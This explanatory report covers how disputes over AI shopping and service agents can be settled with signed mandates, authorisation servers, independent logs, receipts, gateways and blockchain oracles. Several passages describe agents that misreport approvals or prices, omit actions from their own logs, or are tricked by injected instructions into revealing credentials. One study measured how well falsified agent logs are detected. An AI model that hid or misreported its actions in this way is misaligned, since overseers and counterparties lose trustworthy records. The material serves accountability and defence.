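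To let the agent shop alone, the user first approves open mandates that contain the user's limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its private key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the cart against the user's limits, and the credential provider and processor check the payment.

| Record | Who signs it | Main contents | Question it can help settle |
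|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout record | Merchant | Items, price and possibly other terms | What did the merchant offer? |
| Open Checkout Mandate | User or agent's provider | Acceptable items and merchants | Could the agent buy this item here? |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User or agent's provider; the agent if the user is absent | The merchant's checkout record and its hash | Which cart did the user or agent approve? |
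| Open Payment Mandate | User or agent's provider | Limits on amounts, payees, dates and repeat payments | Could the agent pay this much? |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User or agent's provider; the agent if the user is absent | Amount, payee, payment method and checkout hash | Which payment did the user or agent approve, and for which cart? |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Acceptance or rejection | Did the order and the payment go through? |

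Who signed matters a great deal if the user denies having approved anything. AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to sign. The user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, held for example in a digital wallet. The company signs after obtaining the user's consent, and merchants have to trust that company. Its signature proves that it recorded a consent, which is weaker evidence of the user's approval than the user's own signature. The company also has an interest in the outcome, because the user may blame its agent for the purchase.

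The mandates could help in the translation case if the merchant's checkout record included the terms of service. If one of those terms was that the seller would time calls at its server, the buyer could hardly deny that its agent had agreed to it. But AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout record to other standards, and a record with only "translation, one month, $600" would not help.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to verify the records in a dispute. An adjudicator recomputes the hashes, checks the mandates under the rules that applied at the time of purchase, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The specification does not cover what happens next, how long the parties must keep the records, or how an adjudicator obtains them. This gap could cause trouble in chargebacks. The card network may have the Payment Mandate, which contains a hash of the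 cart but not the cart itself. Somebody has to ask the merchant or the shopping agent for the Checkout Mandate, and AP2 does not yet automate this request.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both launched in 2025, are meant to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Under Visa's protocol, the agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa has listed. The signature also covers whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard also registers agents and issues them "agentic tokens", which replace the card number and tie the payment to a particular agent. Visa's signature is therefore good evidence that a recognised agent visited the merchant's website, and Mastercard's token is good evidence that a registered agent used the card.

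### Approval outside the agent's own interface

Many agents ask "Shall I go ahead?" and wait for the user to click a button. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that such a click is not enough. Their text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and is continuing the work under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims, where "aims" stands for "agent identity management system".

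Under the July 2026 text, a confirmation in the agent's interface counts only if it leads to permission from an *authorisation server*, a separate system that decides which requests to allow. When the agent asks for permission, the server can notify the user through an authenticator app on their phone. If the user approves, the server issues a token that the agent can show to the seller.

This protects the user against a faulty or hijacked agent, which might display a price of $60 and then order something for $600, or report a click that never happened. It also protects an honest provider. If the only record of the click comes from the provider's own software, a user who regrets a purchase can deny making it, and the provider has no more independent evidence to offer. With an authorisation server, a third system also records the request and the response. The draft also forbids giving the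 language model access to the agent's credentials, so that an attacker can't trick the model into revealing them.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that the existing method of sending approval requests to a phone doesn't work well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task. They also leave open how an agent should turn a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions. According to the minutes of a working-group meeting in June (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported taking on the work but thought the proposal felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted a clearer account of how its parts fit together, particularly for authorisation.

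### When is the principal legally bound?

A technical permission is evidence of legal authority, but the two can differ. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a human agent can bind a principal to a deal the principal never authorised, if the principal's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. South and colleagues note that it is uncertain how doctrines like this will apply to autonomous software. They argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need for such doctrines, since a seller could check the permission instead of relying on appearances.

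The main state law on electronic contracts in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A company therefore can't escape a purchase contract just by showing that nobody there had read it.

Section 9, rather than Section 14, determines whose software it was. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The seller can prove the connection in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. A valid chain of tokens would be natural evidence, but emails, account records and earlier payments could also serve.

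The Act also covers errors. If the parties agreed on a security procedure and one of them ignored it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. Under certain conditions, an individual can also get relief for a mistake they made while dealing with the other side's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. Neither rule clearly helps a buyer whose own agent chose badly. The buyer's best claim may be against the agent's provider, if the provider's terms allow one.

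The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, has a more explicit rule on attribution. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed by whatever procedure they have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Two companies could thus agree that any order signed with a certain key counts as the buyer's. That would make orders easy to prove, but the buyer would bear the loss if someone stole the key.

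Under the Model Law, the other party also can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the buyer's agent orders 1,000 identical subscriptions for $600,000 instead of one for $600. The seller should probably have known that the buyer did not expect this. The buyer would have a much weaker case if the agent had ordered a single subscription to a mediocre service, because nothing about that order would look odd to the seller.

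It is less clear what a seller "should have known" if its own agent accepted the order and no employee saw it. A court might ask what a reasonably designed system would have flagged. A model law also has no legal force until a country enacts it, and the country may change it first.

### "Find a good translation service under $700"

Suppose a manager at the buyer's company types this instruction, wanting a recommendation, and the agent buys the $600 plan. Even if "find" included permission to buy, it is unclear whether the $700 limit was per month or for the whole contract, and whether a service that is late on 5% of calls is "good".

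If the agent uses AP2 without the manager present, it has to turn the sentence into an open mandate for the manager to sign. AP2's standard constraints cover items, merchants, amounts, dates and payment methods, but not quality. The mandate can limit the choice of items only by listing the identifiers of acceptable ones. The agent could search first and ask the manager to approve a shortlist of three plans, or it could leave out the list and ask for approval of only the merchants and the price limit. Either way, the signed mandate would not include the word "good".

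Developers can add new constraints, such as "at least 95% of calls within 200 milliseconds", if they define how software should evaluate them. This is possible for a promised speed but much harder for a word like "good". A merchant whose software does not recognise a constraint must treat it as unmet, and can ask the manager to return to approve the final purchase. AP2 also lets merchants require this confirmation if they are unsure whether they can meet the user's needs. Confirmation makes a dispute less likely, but it defeats some of the purpose of having an agent.

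AP2 defines price ranges in whole cents, so "under $700" becomes a maximum of 69,999. But one example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, while another uses 20,000 for a limit of $200. A developer who followed the first example could set a limit that was off by a factor of 100.

Repeat payments can make a bigger difference. If the mandate allows 12 monthly payments and limits only the size of each one, the agent can spend up to $8,399.88 (12 × $699.99). At $600 a month, the service would cost $7,200 a year. Adding a total budget of $700 would block the second payment, because the first two would total $1,200. The manager would have signed a valid mandate either way, and may not have noticed the difference on a phone screen.

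South and colleagues also worry about this kind of error. They propose having a language model translate the user's words into precise rules for the user to review, but they warn that users may miss subtle mistakes and that frequent approval requests can teach people to click without reading.

If the manager did approve the shortlist and everything checks out, the seller has strong evidence that the company authorised the purchase. The manager can still complain about the agent's judgement, but the most important evidence for that is the original instruction, which the mandate does not contain. The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, partly addresses this by allowing the permission to include a hash of what the user typed. If the manager or the provider has kept the text, checking it against the hash would settle whether the manager wrote "under $700" or "under $700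 a month", but not what counts as good.

The outcome could be different if the manager had only typed "sounds fine" in the chat and never signed a mandate. By the standard of Kasselman and colleagues, the agent would have had no authorisation. A court might still hold the company to the purchase, for instance if the company had paid for six earlier orders by the same agent without complaint. The seller could then argue that the company had made the agent appear to have permission. That argument would be much weaker if this were the agent's first order and the seller had asked for no proof.

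### Privacy, surveillance and shared accounts

The main objection to all these methods is that they make it easier to find out who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. An attacker who obtained the activity records linked to an agent's ID could also learn which services the agent often uses and plant malicious instructions there.

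A link between an agent and a person does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when someone needs it, such as for legal action, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. For some purposes, the counterparty needs to know only that a real person is responsible. This seems adequate for a $600 purchase, where the seller doesn't need the buyer's identity unless there is a dispute. But someone still has to decide which requests to grant, and a criminal who breaks into the intermediary's files gets every user's identity. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't be appropriate for every use of agents.

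If every service checks an agent's credentials with the same identity provider, that provider can track what the agent does across all of them. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the user, which makes it harder for services to combine their records. Another option is a *verifiable credential*, a signed record that a service can check without always going through a single identity provider. It can also show selected facts, such as the user's authorisation to spend up to $700, without revealing the user's other details.

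These replies have drawbacks. Users still need a way to revoke a verifiable credential, and South and colleagues acknowledge that the established systems have better-tested support for revocation. Protecting privacy can also conflict with the need for evidence. AP2 has agents disclose only the parts of a mandate that a merchant needs, so the merchant might see that the user accepted its plan without seeing which rival plans were on the list. That is sensible during the sale, but if the user later complains that the agent ignored a better option, the merchant's copy will not show the alternatives, and the adjudicator will need the full mandate from the agent.

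Shared accounts make it harder to prove who acted, because a signature identifies a key that several people may be able to use. If five employees share one login, a valid token shows that one of them probably started a purchase, but not which one. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using fixed access keys to identify agents, because these keys tend to be long-lived and do not show who is using them. They want each agent to have its own identifier, and logs to record the person or system the agent was acting for.

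Separate credentials take more work to set up, and a small company may not bother. The seller might not mind, since it usually needs to bind the company, not a particular employee. The company has more reason to care because it may want to know who ignored its spending rules. In a family, who approved the purchase can decide the whole dispute. If a teenager asks an agent to buy something with a parent's account and the parent's phone accepts both their fingerprints, the signed mandate will look the same as if the parent had approved the purchase.

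## What can an agent's log prove, and what can it not?

A mandate can't show how quickly the seller answered the calls. The parties have to rely on logs for that, and each log comes from software that one of them controls. Signatures, hash chains and timestamps protect the entries in the seller's log, but the buyer still can't tell whether the log ever contained all the late calls.

### Claims that records can settle

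Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, begin with the claim, before anyone opens a log. They call a claim about an agent *auditable* if it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent had to follow, including the version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
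- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" fails this test. So does "we answered on time", because it leaves out which clock was used and what period the claim covers. The definition draws on professional assurance, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner considers whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Fixing the decision rule early matters even more between opposing parties, since each would otherwise pick the rule that suits its own numbers.

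An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authenticated action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach is that something was missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if every recorded action conforms and there is evidence that the records captured every action. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. In that case, who loses the money depends on the burden of proof.

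### One claim about emails

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each of these emails needs a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

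The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents at once. Three records could settle it: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. The verdict depends on which evidence the auditor has:

1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. A configuration does not record any emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.
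2. For one email, all three records agree. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email met the policy, but the claim covers every such email in March.
3. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant for it. This one email contradicts the claim, even if the user did want to send it.
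4. For a third email, the agent's log again names no grant, but a storage migration wiped out the server's entries for the hour in question. The grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable.
5. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is undecidable too, until another record shows who sent it.

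The contradiction holds only if the server's log is complete. If the user could have approved the press email during the lost hour, the log might be missing that grant, and the contradiction would disappear.

### Why signatures cannot make up for a missing record

The fifth situation is an instance of a general result that Zhao and colleagues prove from a few assumptions. The *audited party*, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. An *independent writer*, such as the mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.

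A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule uses only the records. It is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

If the same records could exist whether a claim is true or false, a sound rule must return "undecidable". The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it would be the same in both cases, and a verdict of true or false would be wrong in one of them.

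Now suppose that the agent could always have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record that the rule reads. This is the case, for example, if the rule reads only the agent's log. The rule can then never return "supported":

1. Take any world in which the claim is true.
2. Imagine a second world with the same history, except that the agent also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log.
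3. The agent's log is the same in both worlds because the agent omitted the email. The independent records are the same because we assumed that this email could escape them.
4. The claim is true in the first world and false in the second, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

If the claim was false to begin with, "supported" would be wrong anyway.

Better cryptography cannot show that a log is complete. The agent's signatures and hash chain cover only the entries it chose to write, so they can be the same whether or not it left something out. An outsider who holds a fingerprint of the log could prove that nobody changed the entries later (integrity), but not that the agent recorded everything. Similarly, if only the audited party records that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it.

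This analysis assumes that the audited party never invents entries, but a seller with $600 at stake might. Without that assumption, it is even harder to support a claim, because more histories fit the same records. Assuming that the independent writer is accurate is riskier, because a gateway with a faulty clock could lead to a confident but wrong verdict.

The translation claim also differs from the email claim because it concerns a share of the calls, so one omitted late call would hardly matter. If the seller's log shows 96,200 of 100,000 calls on time and nobody else counted the calls, the seller would have to leave out at least 1,264 late ones to hide a true share below 95%. If both sides agree that there were exactly 100,000 calls, the seller can't have left any out, because the log would be too short. An agreed total is therefore an easy way to check that the log is complete, but it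 doesn't show whether the recorded durations are true.

### Why one exception can be enough

An auditor needs much less evidence to contradict a claim about every action than to support it. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email covered by P-7, and the complete log of grants contains no grant for it. Under the assumptions, the independent writers are accurate and the agent does not invent actions, so the agent sent the email in every world with these records. Because the log is complete, the email had no grant in any of these worlds. The claim is therefore false in all of them, and the auditor doesn't need to know about any other email.

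Disproving a claim about a percentage takes more exceptions. Suppose the seller promised that 95% of calls would be on time, and both sides agree that there were 100,000 calls. The buyer can show that the seller broke the promise by authenticating 5,001 late calls, even if the records of all the others are lost. Likewise, 95,000 authenticated on-time calls would be enough to show that the seller kept it. But the buyer can't use its own log to convince a sceptical seller that calls were late, because the buyer could have changed the times.

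Brandes (2026) similarly concludes in *Record Sufficiency* that a record of a decision can be false even if a program finds that it has all the required fields and that they are consistent. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Most of the respondents who had noticed a change from stricter record-keeping thought it was positive, so the survey gives little reason to keep fewer records. But it suggests that the parties should check records against evidence from outside the organisation that wrote them.

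### Records that someone else writes

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a hash chain over a log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 injected falsifications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Most agents don't have an outside log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts only one action at a time from the model. If the model outputs several at once, the program rejects the output and prompts the model again, but it saves neither the rejected output nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had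 a second log.

Reading one log more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Whether a record is independent depends on who is relying on it. In the email case, the firm's own IT staff run the gateway. An internal auditor who worries about the team behind the agent may accept the gateway's record, but a customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to trust it. Whoever operated Dai and colleagues' outside log could likewise have rewritten it, so they compared it with copies that the AI model's provider had stored. All 708 calls compared matched exactly.

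### Receipts and the problem of going first

The parties can also create evidence together. With a *countersigned receipt*, the recipient signs a statement that it received a particular message, identified by its hash. In the translation case, the buyer's agent could sign a receipt with the hash of the seller's agent's reply and the time it arrived. The buyer could then hardly deny having received that reply.

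The time on the receipt is less reliable. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, point out that only the recipient knows when an item arrived over the network. A recipient can claim that it came too late to be useful, and even a trusted third party can't tell whether this is true. They suggest that secure hardware on the recipient's machine might help. Without it, a receipt that gives 215 milliseconds proves only that the buyer's agent reported that figure at the time, which is still better evidence than a figure first reported after the dispute began.

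A receipt also needs a signature from the buyer, who may prefer not to sign. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep the translation and withhold the receipt, but if the buyer signs first, the seller can keep the receipt and send nothing. *Fair exchange* means that either both sides get what they wanted or neither does.

Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties can't guarantee this by themselves in a large class of protocols. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) restates the result for an exchange of signatures. It covers any protocol with a decisive message, which takes its recipient from being unable to compute any part of the signature to being able to compute all of it.

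Some message must be the first to give either side the other's complete signature. Suppose Alice sends it to Bob. Bob now has Alice's signature, but Alice doesn't yet have Bob's, because no earlier message completed a signature and sending this one gives her no new information. Bob can stop there and keep his advantage. Adding another round of confirmations only changes which message gives one side this advantage.

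Even and colleagues avoid the decisive message by having the parties take turns revealing their secrets one bit at a time. Each missing bit doubles the work of guessing the rest, so a party that quits one bit ahead needs about half as much computing as the other to finish. The method is only approximately fair, and it assumes that the two have similar computing power. A company with 1,000 times as much computing power as its customer would have an advantage worth about ten bits.

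*Fair Exchange* explains that on a network with no limit on delays, a party waiting for a message can't tell whether the other side has quit or the connection is slow. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that even in a model where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange is impossible without a participant that everyone trusts in advance.

The simplest remedy is a third party that collects both items, checks them and passes them on, but it need not handle every exchange. The contract protocol in *A fair protocol for signing contracts* needs a judge only if there is a dispute, and it works even if the parties have very different computing power. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" exchange of signatures, in which the third party steps in only if someone cheats or crashes. Either side can end the exchange in good time without the other's cooperation.

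One way to do this is for the buyer's agent to first send an encrypted receipt, with a proof that the third party could decrypt it to get a valid receipt. The seller's agent then sends the translation, and the buyer's agent sends back the readable receipt. If the buyer's agent doesn't send it, the seller gives the translation to the third party, which passes it on to the buyer and decrypts the receipt for the seller.

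This would be excessive for a translation that costs 0.6 cents. The seller could instead ask the buyer's agent to sign one receipt every night, covering the day's replies and their arrival times. If the buyer's agent refuses, the seller can suspend the service after risking about $20, a thirtieth of the monthly price. Nightly receipts don't guarantee fairness, but they keep the loss from an unfair outcome small. The two sides would also discover on the first night that they were using different clocks, when it is still easy to agree on one.

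### Keeping authorship, receipt and authority apart

Suppose the buyer's agent writes to the seller's agent on the tenth day: "From now on, we measure the time at our end." At the end of the month, the seller denies that this changed anything. The buyer produces the signed message, and the adjudicator has to decide how much it proves.

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, propose that the parties keep an *evidence bundle* for each important message. A reviewer can check the bundle later without access to either company's systems. Its parts support different claims:

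- The sender's signature shows authorship. It doesn't show that anyone received the message.
- Log evidence shows that the message was in a particular log at a particular *checkpoint*, a signed fingerprint of the whole log. With a tree of hashes, this takes about 17 hashes for a log of 100,000 messages, so the reviewer doesn't need the other 99,999.
- A receipt needs the receiver's own signature. Neither a successful transmission nor an entry in a log counts as a substitute.
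- A chain of signed permissions shows delegation, meaning that the agent was allowed to act for its principal in this matter.

Optional evidence from a *witness*, a service that also signs the checkpoints, makes it harder to present a different version of the log later.

With all of these, the buyer could prove that its agent wrote the message, had authority to do so, and got a receipt from the seller's agent. It still couldn't prove that the seller agreed to new terms, because in this design a receipt means only that the receiver accepted the message for processing. To prove agreement, the buyer would need a signed acceptance and evidence that the seller's agent had authority to give one.

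The reviewer's software accepts a bundle only if it passes every check the applicable policy requires. More bundles pass under a weaker policy, but they support fewer claims, so a party could gain by choosing the policy after the dispute starts. Alshammari and Bahsi assume that the organisations agreed on the policy before the dispute and kept the right version.

The researchers tested a prototype on 300 synthetic healthcare cases with four messages each. The strictest policy rejected all 17 faulty bundles in the original set of tests. These tests show that the checks catch the faults the researchers chose, but not that a determined cheat would fail. The prototype's log and witness also ran under the same administration. Two companies in a real dispute would want a witness that neither controlled.

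### What a third party's gateway would add

In the translation case, the parties could have the following records:

| Record | Writer | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Seller, with the buyer's signed acceptance | Which clock counts, if the terms name one | How fast the calls were |
| Server log | Seller | Time spent at the server | Network delay, and whether the seller omitted or changed entries |
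| Client log | Buyer | Total time until receipt | Whether the buyer's machine caused the delay or the buyer changed entries |
| Signed replies | Seller | Which translations the seller produced | When they arrived |
| Signed receipts | Buyer | Which replies the buyer acknowledged | Whether the stated times are true |
| Gateway log | Third party | Which calls passed through, and how long each reply took to reach the gateway | Delay between the gateway and the buyer |

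A gateway is a server that all the calls pass through. The buyer sends a request to the gateway, which records the time and forwards the request to the seller. When the reply arrives, the gateway records the time again and forwards the reply to the buyer. A company that neither principal controls should run the gateway.

Comparing the gateway's records with the seller's log shows calls that are missing from either one. A call that only the gateway recorded means the seller's log is incomplete, and if a call appears only in the seller's log, someone should explain where it came from. This works only if no call can bypass the gateway. The seller could enforce this by rejecting calls from anywhere else, or the parties could agree that only calls through the gateway count towards the 95%.

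The gateway's times also make it harder to lie about durations. A reply that took 240 milliseconds at the server can't have reached the gateway in less time. If the seller changes the entry to 190, the change adds 50 milliseconds to the apparent network delay for that call. Thousands of these increases, all on calls that would otherwise have been late, would be hard to explain.

But the gateway's measurement depends on where it sits between the parties. In the first section's example, a call took 180 milliseconds at the server and 35 on the network. If 10 of those 35 milliseconds fall between the seller and the gateway, the gateway measures 190 and the call is on time. If 25 do, it measures 205 and the call is late. The measurement will tend to match the log of whichever party is closer to the gateway, so the parties need to agree on the gateway's location as well as its operator. The gateway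 may also slow calls slightly, and that delay should not count against the seller.

An auditable version of the seller's promise might read: "Of the 100,000 calls that pass through the gateway this month, at least 95,000 receive a complete reply within 200 milliseconds, according to the gateway's log. Retries count as separate calls." This wording specifies the scope, the record and the decision rule, and the contract would name whoever writes the log.

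The gateway should make its own observations instead of collecting reports from the two agents. An experiment on computer networks illustrates why. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, had AI agents configure networks while a separate *broker* gathered evidence of the results in records the agents could not alter. They then presented 27 sets of evidence that came from the wrong device, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, including nine in which the network had since failed. Checking the broker's records of source and time led to the rejection of all 27. The test covered only three network tasks, but the same checks would be useful for a log that one party submits in a dispute.

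Even a gateway operator that the seller doesn't own has a reason to keep the seller happy if it serves that seller in thousands of contracts. The gateway's records also can't show whether the translations were any good.

### The privacy cost of a second record

A gateway that stores every text would hold a copy of everything the buyer sent for translation, possibly including contracts, medical letters or unpublished plans. A break-in could harm people outside the dispute. Even without the texts, a competitor might work out when the buyer was busy from the number and timing of the calls.

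The second record can be much smaller than the first. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it contain only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on who can see them and how long the operator keeps them. For a dispute about speed, the gateway needs to record a number and two timestamps for each call. It can also record hashes of the request and the reply, while encryption between buyer and seller hides the texts. At about 100 bytes per call, the record for the whole month would take up 10 megabytes. Dai and colleagues kept much more detail. Their outside log had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version they stored was 2.78 times the size.

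If the parties later dispute the content of a translation, one of them can hand over the text, and the adjudicator can check it against the gateway's hash without seeing any other texts. However, a hash doesn't keep a short text very private, because someone who suspects that a message was "Yes, we accept" can hash those words and compare the results. The parties can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it, but they have to keep that number for as long as they may need the evidence.

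Storing less information can also limit which disputes a record helps resolve. A record designed for disputes about speed may not help if the parties later disagree about who sent a call, and nobody can add the missing fields afterwards.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for these systems. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The new date for AI built into certain regulated products is 2 August 2028.

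Many agents that buy things will probably fall outside these categories, since the duty depends on the product or the use. Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, as Zhao and colleagues note. So a company could comply with a log that only its own software writes.

The technical standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. It was at the final-draft stage in September 2026. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, from CEN/CLC, covers how to implement logging and which events the organisation using the system should be able to monitor, according to VDE, a German technical association. It is due to be published on 30 May 2027.

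Common formats would make it easier to match two logs call by call. The contract will mostly determine whether a buyer can obtain the seller's log or have a third party keep another log.

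## How does an oracle decide a contested fact for a smart contract?

Suppose the buyer and seller put the $600 into a smart contract that pays the seller only if at least 95% of calls were on time. Even if a third party's gateway has recorded every call, the contract's code can't read the log. Someone has to supply the percentage, and the losing side may dispute it.

### Why the program can't look for itself

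A blockchain depends on many computers running the same program and getting the same result. If the program could read a web page, one computer might read 94.9% and another, a second later, 95.1%. They would then record different owners for the $600. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives this as the reason smart contracts have no direct access to outside information.

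The usual solution is for someone to write the fact onto the blockchain as data, so that every computer reads the same copy. The computers will then agree even if the data is false. Getting reliable facts onto a blockchain is called the *oracle problem*. Mistakes can be expensive because the code pays out automatically. Kota cites 41 attacks in 2022 that took more than $400 million from blockchain finance programs by manipulating oracles.

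### Taking the median of many reports

Chainlink, the largest oracle network, uses many independent operators. Each runs a *node*, a computer that fetches data from outside the blockchain, and the network combines the nodes' reports into one answer. For numbers, the answer is usually the median, the middle value when they are in order.

Suppose seven nodes report the percentage of punctual calls. Four honest nodes report 94.1, 94.2, 94.3 and 94.4, which differ slightly because of rounding and timing. The seller has bribed the other three to report 99. If the contract used the average of all seven reports, 96.3, it would pay the seller, but with the median, 94.4, it refunds the buyer.

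The median stays within the range of honest reports as long as liars are in the minority. Among 2*f* + 1 reports, at least *f* + 1 are at or above the median. If at most *f* nodes lie, at least one of those reports is honest, so the median can't be higher than the highest honest report. By the same argument, it can't be lower than the lowest one. A fourth bribed node would defeat this protection by moving the median to 99. Three bribed nodes could also change the outcome if the honest reports ranged from 94.8 to 95.2, because they could push the median to the top of that range and over the threshold.

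The median does not protect against a bad source that all the nodes share. If seven honest nodes read the seller's dashboard and it shows 96.2%, all seven will report 96.2%, and adding 100 more nodes that read the same dashboard would not help. The nodes need different sources that each made their own measurements, since three websites that copy the seller's figure count as one source. Asset prices suit this design because many exchanges record trades separately. Kota also mentions temperatures and sports scores, and considers Chainlink less suitable for questions that call for judgement.

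### Proving what a website served

A buyer might want to prove that the seller's dashboard displayed 93% last Tuesday, before someone changed it to 96.2%. A screenshot is easy to edit, and the buyer could also fake a recording of the encrypted connection. When a browser opens a secure page, the website proves its identity with a digital signature, but it does not sign the page itself. The browser and the website protect the page with secret keys that they share, so the buyer can write a fake page and encrypt it exactly as the website would have.

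Systems such as TLSNotary and DECO prevent this by giving part of the buyer's keys to a third party, often called a notary, so the buyer can't forge a reply alone. When the reply arrives, the buyer's software commits to the encrypted data, for example with a hash, and only then gets what it needs to check the contents. The notary can confirm that the data came from the website without reading it, and the buyer can later reveal one line of the page and hide the rest.

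A customer in Jake Moffatt's position could have used such a proof to show what Air Canada's chatbot had answered. But the notary has to take part in the original conversation, so nobody can create the proof after a dispute starts. The other side must also trust that the notary did not help the customer forge the page. The proof covers only what the website served, so if the seller's dashboard showed a wrong number on Tuesday, the proof will not reveal the error.

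### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA, a blockchain protocol, avoids most of this work by accepting a claim unless someone objects. In one version, outsiders answer questions that a smart contract has posted. In a newer version, a party can state its own claim, which suits the translation case better. With a $60 bond, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, it would work like this:

1. The seller's agent claims that at least 95% of the calls were on time and puts up $60.
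2. Anyone can challenge the claim by putting up another $60. The *challenge period* is two hours by default, according to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*.
3. If nobody objects, the oracle treats the claim as true. The seller gets its bond back and the smart contract releases the $600.
4. If someone does object, people who have *staked* UMA's tokens, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit, vote on the answer. For 24 hours they submit only a hash of their vote and a random number, so that they can't copy each other. They reveal their votes during the next 24 hours.
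5. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens vote for it. At least 5 million tokens must also take part, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. If the vote falls short, it moves to another round, and after four such moves the question can drop out undecided.
6. The winner gets its own $60 back plus $30 of the loser's bond. The other $30 goes to UMA. Stakers who missed the vote or voted for a losing answer lose 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning one.

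A disputed claim takes two to four days to resolve, according to UMA's *FAQs*. UMA says 99.8% of requests never need a vote, while Kota estimates that people dispute about 1.5% of proposals. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a false claim that nobody notices also counts as settled.

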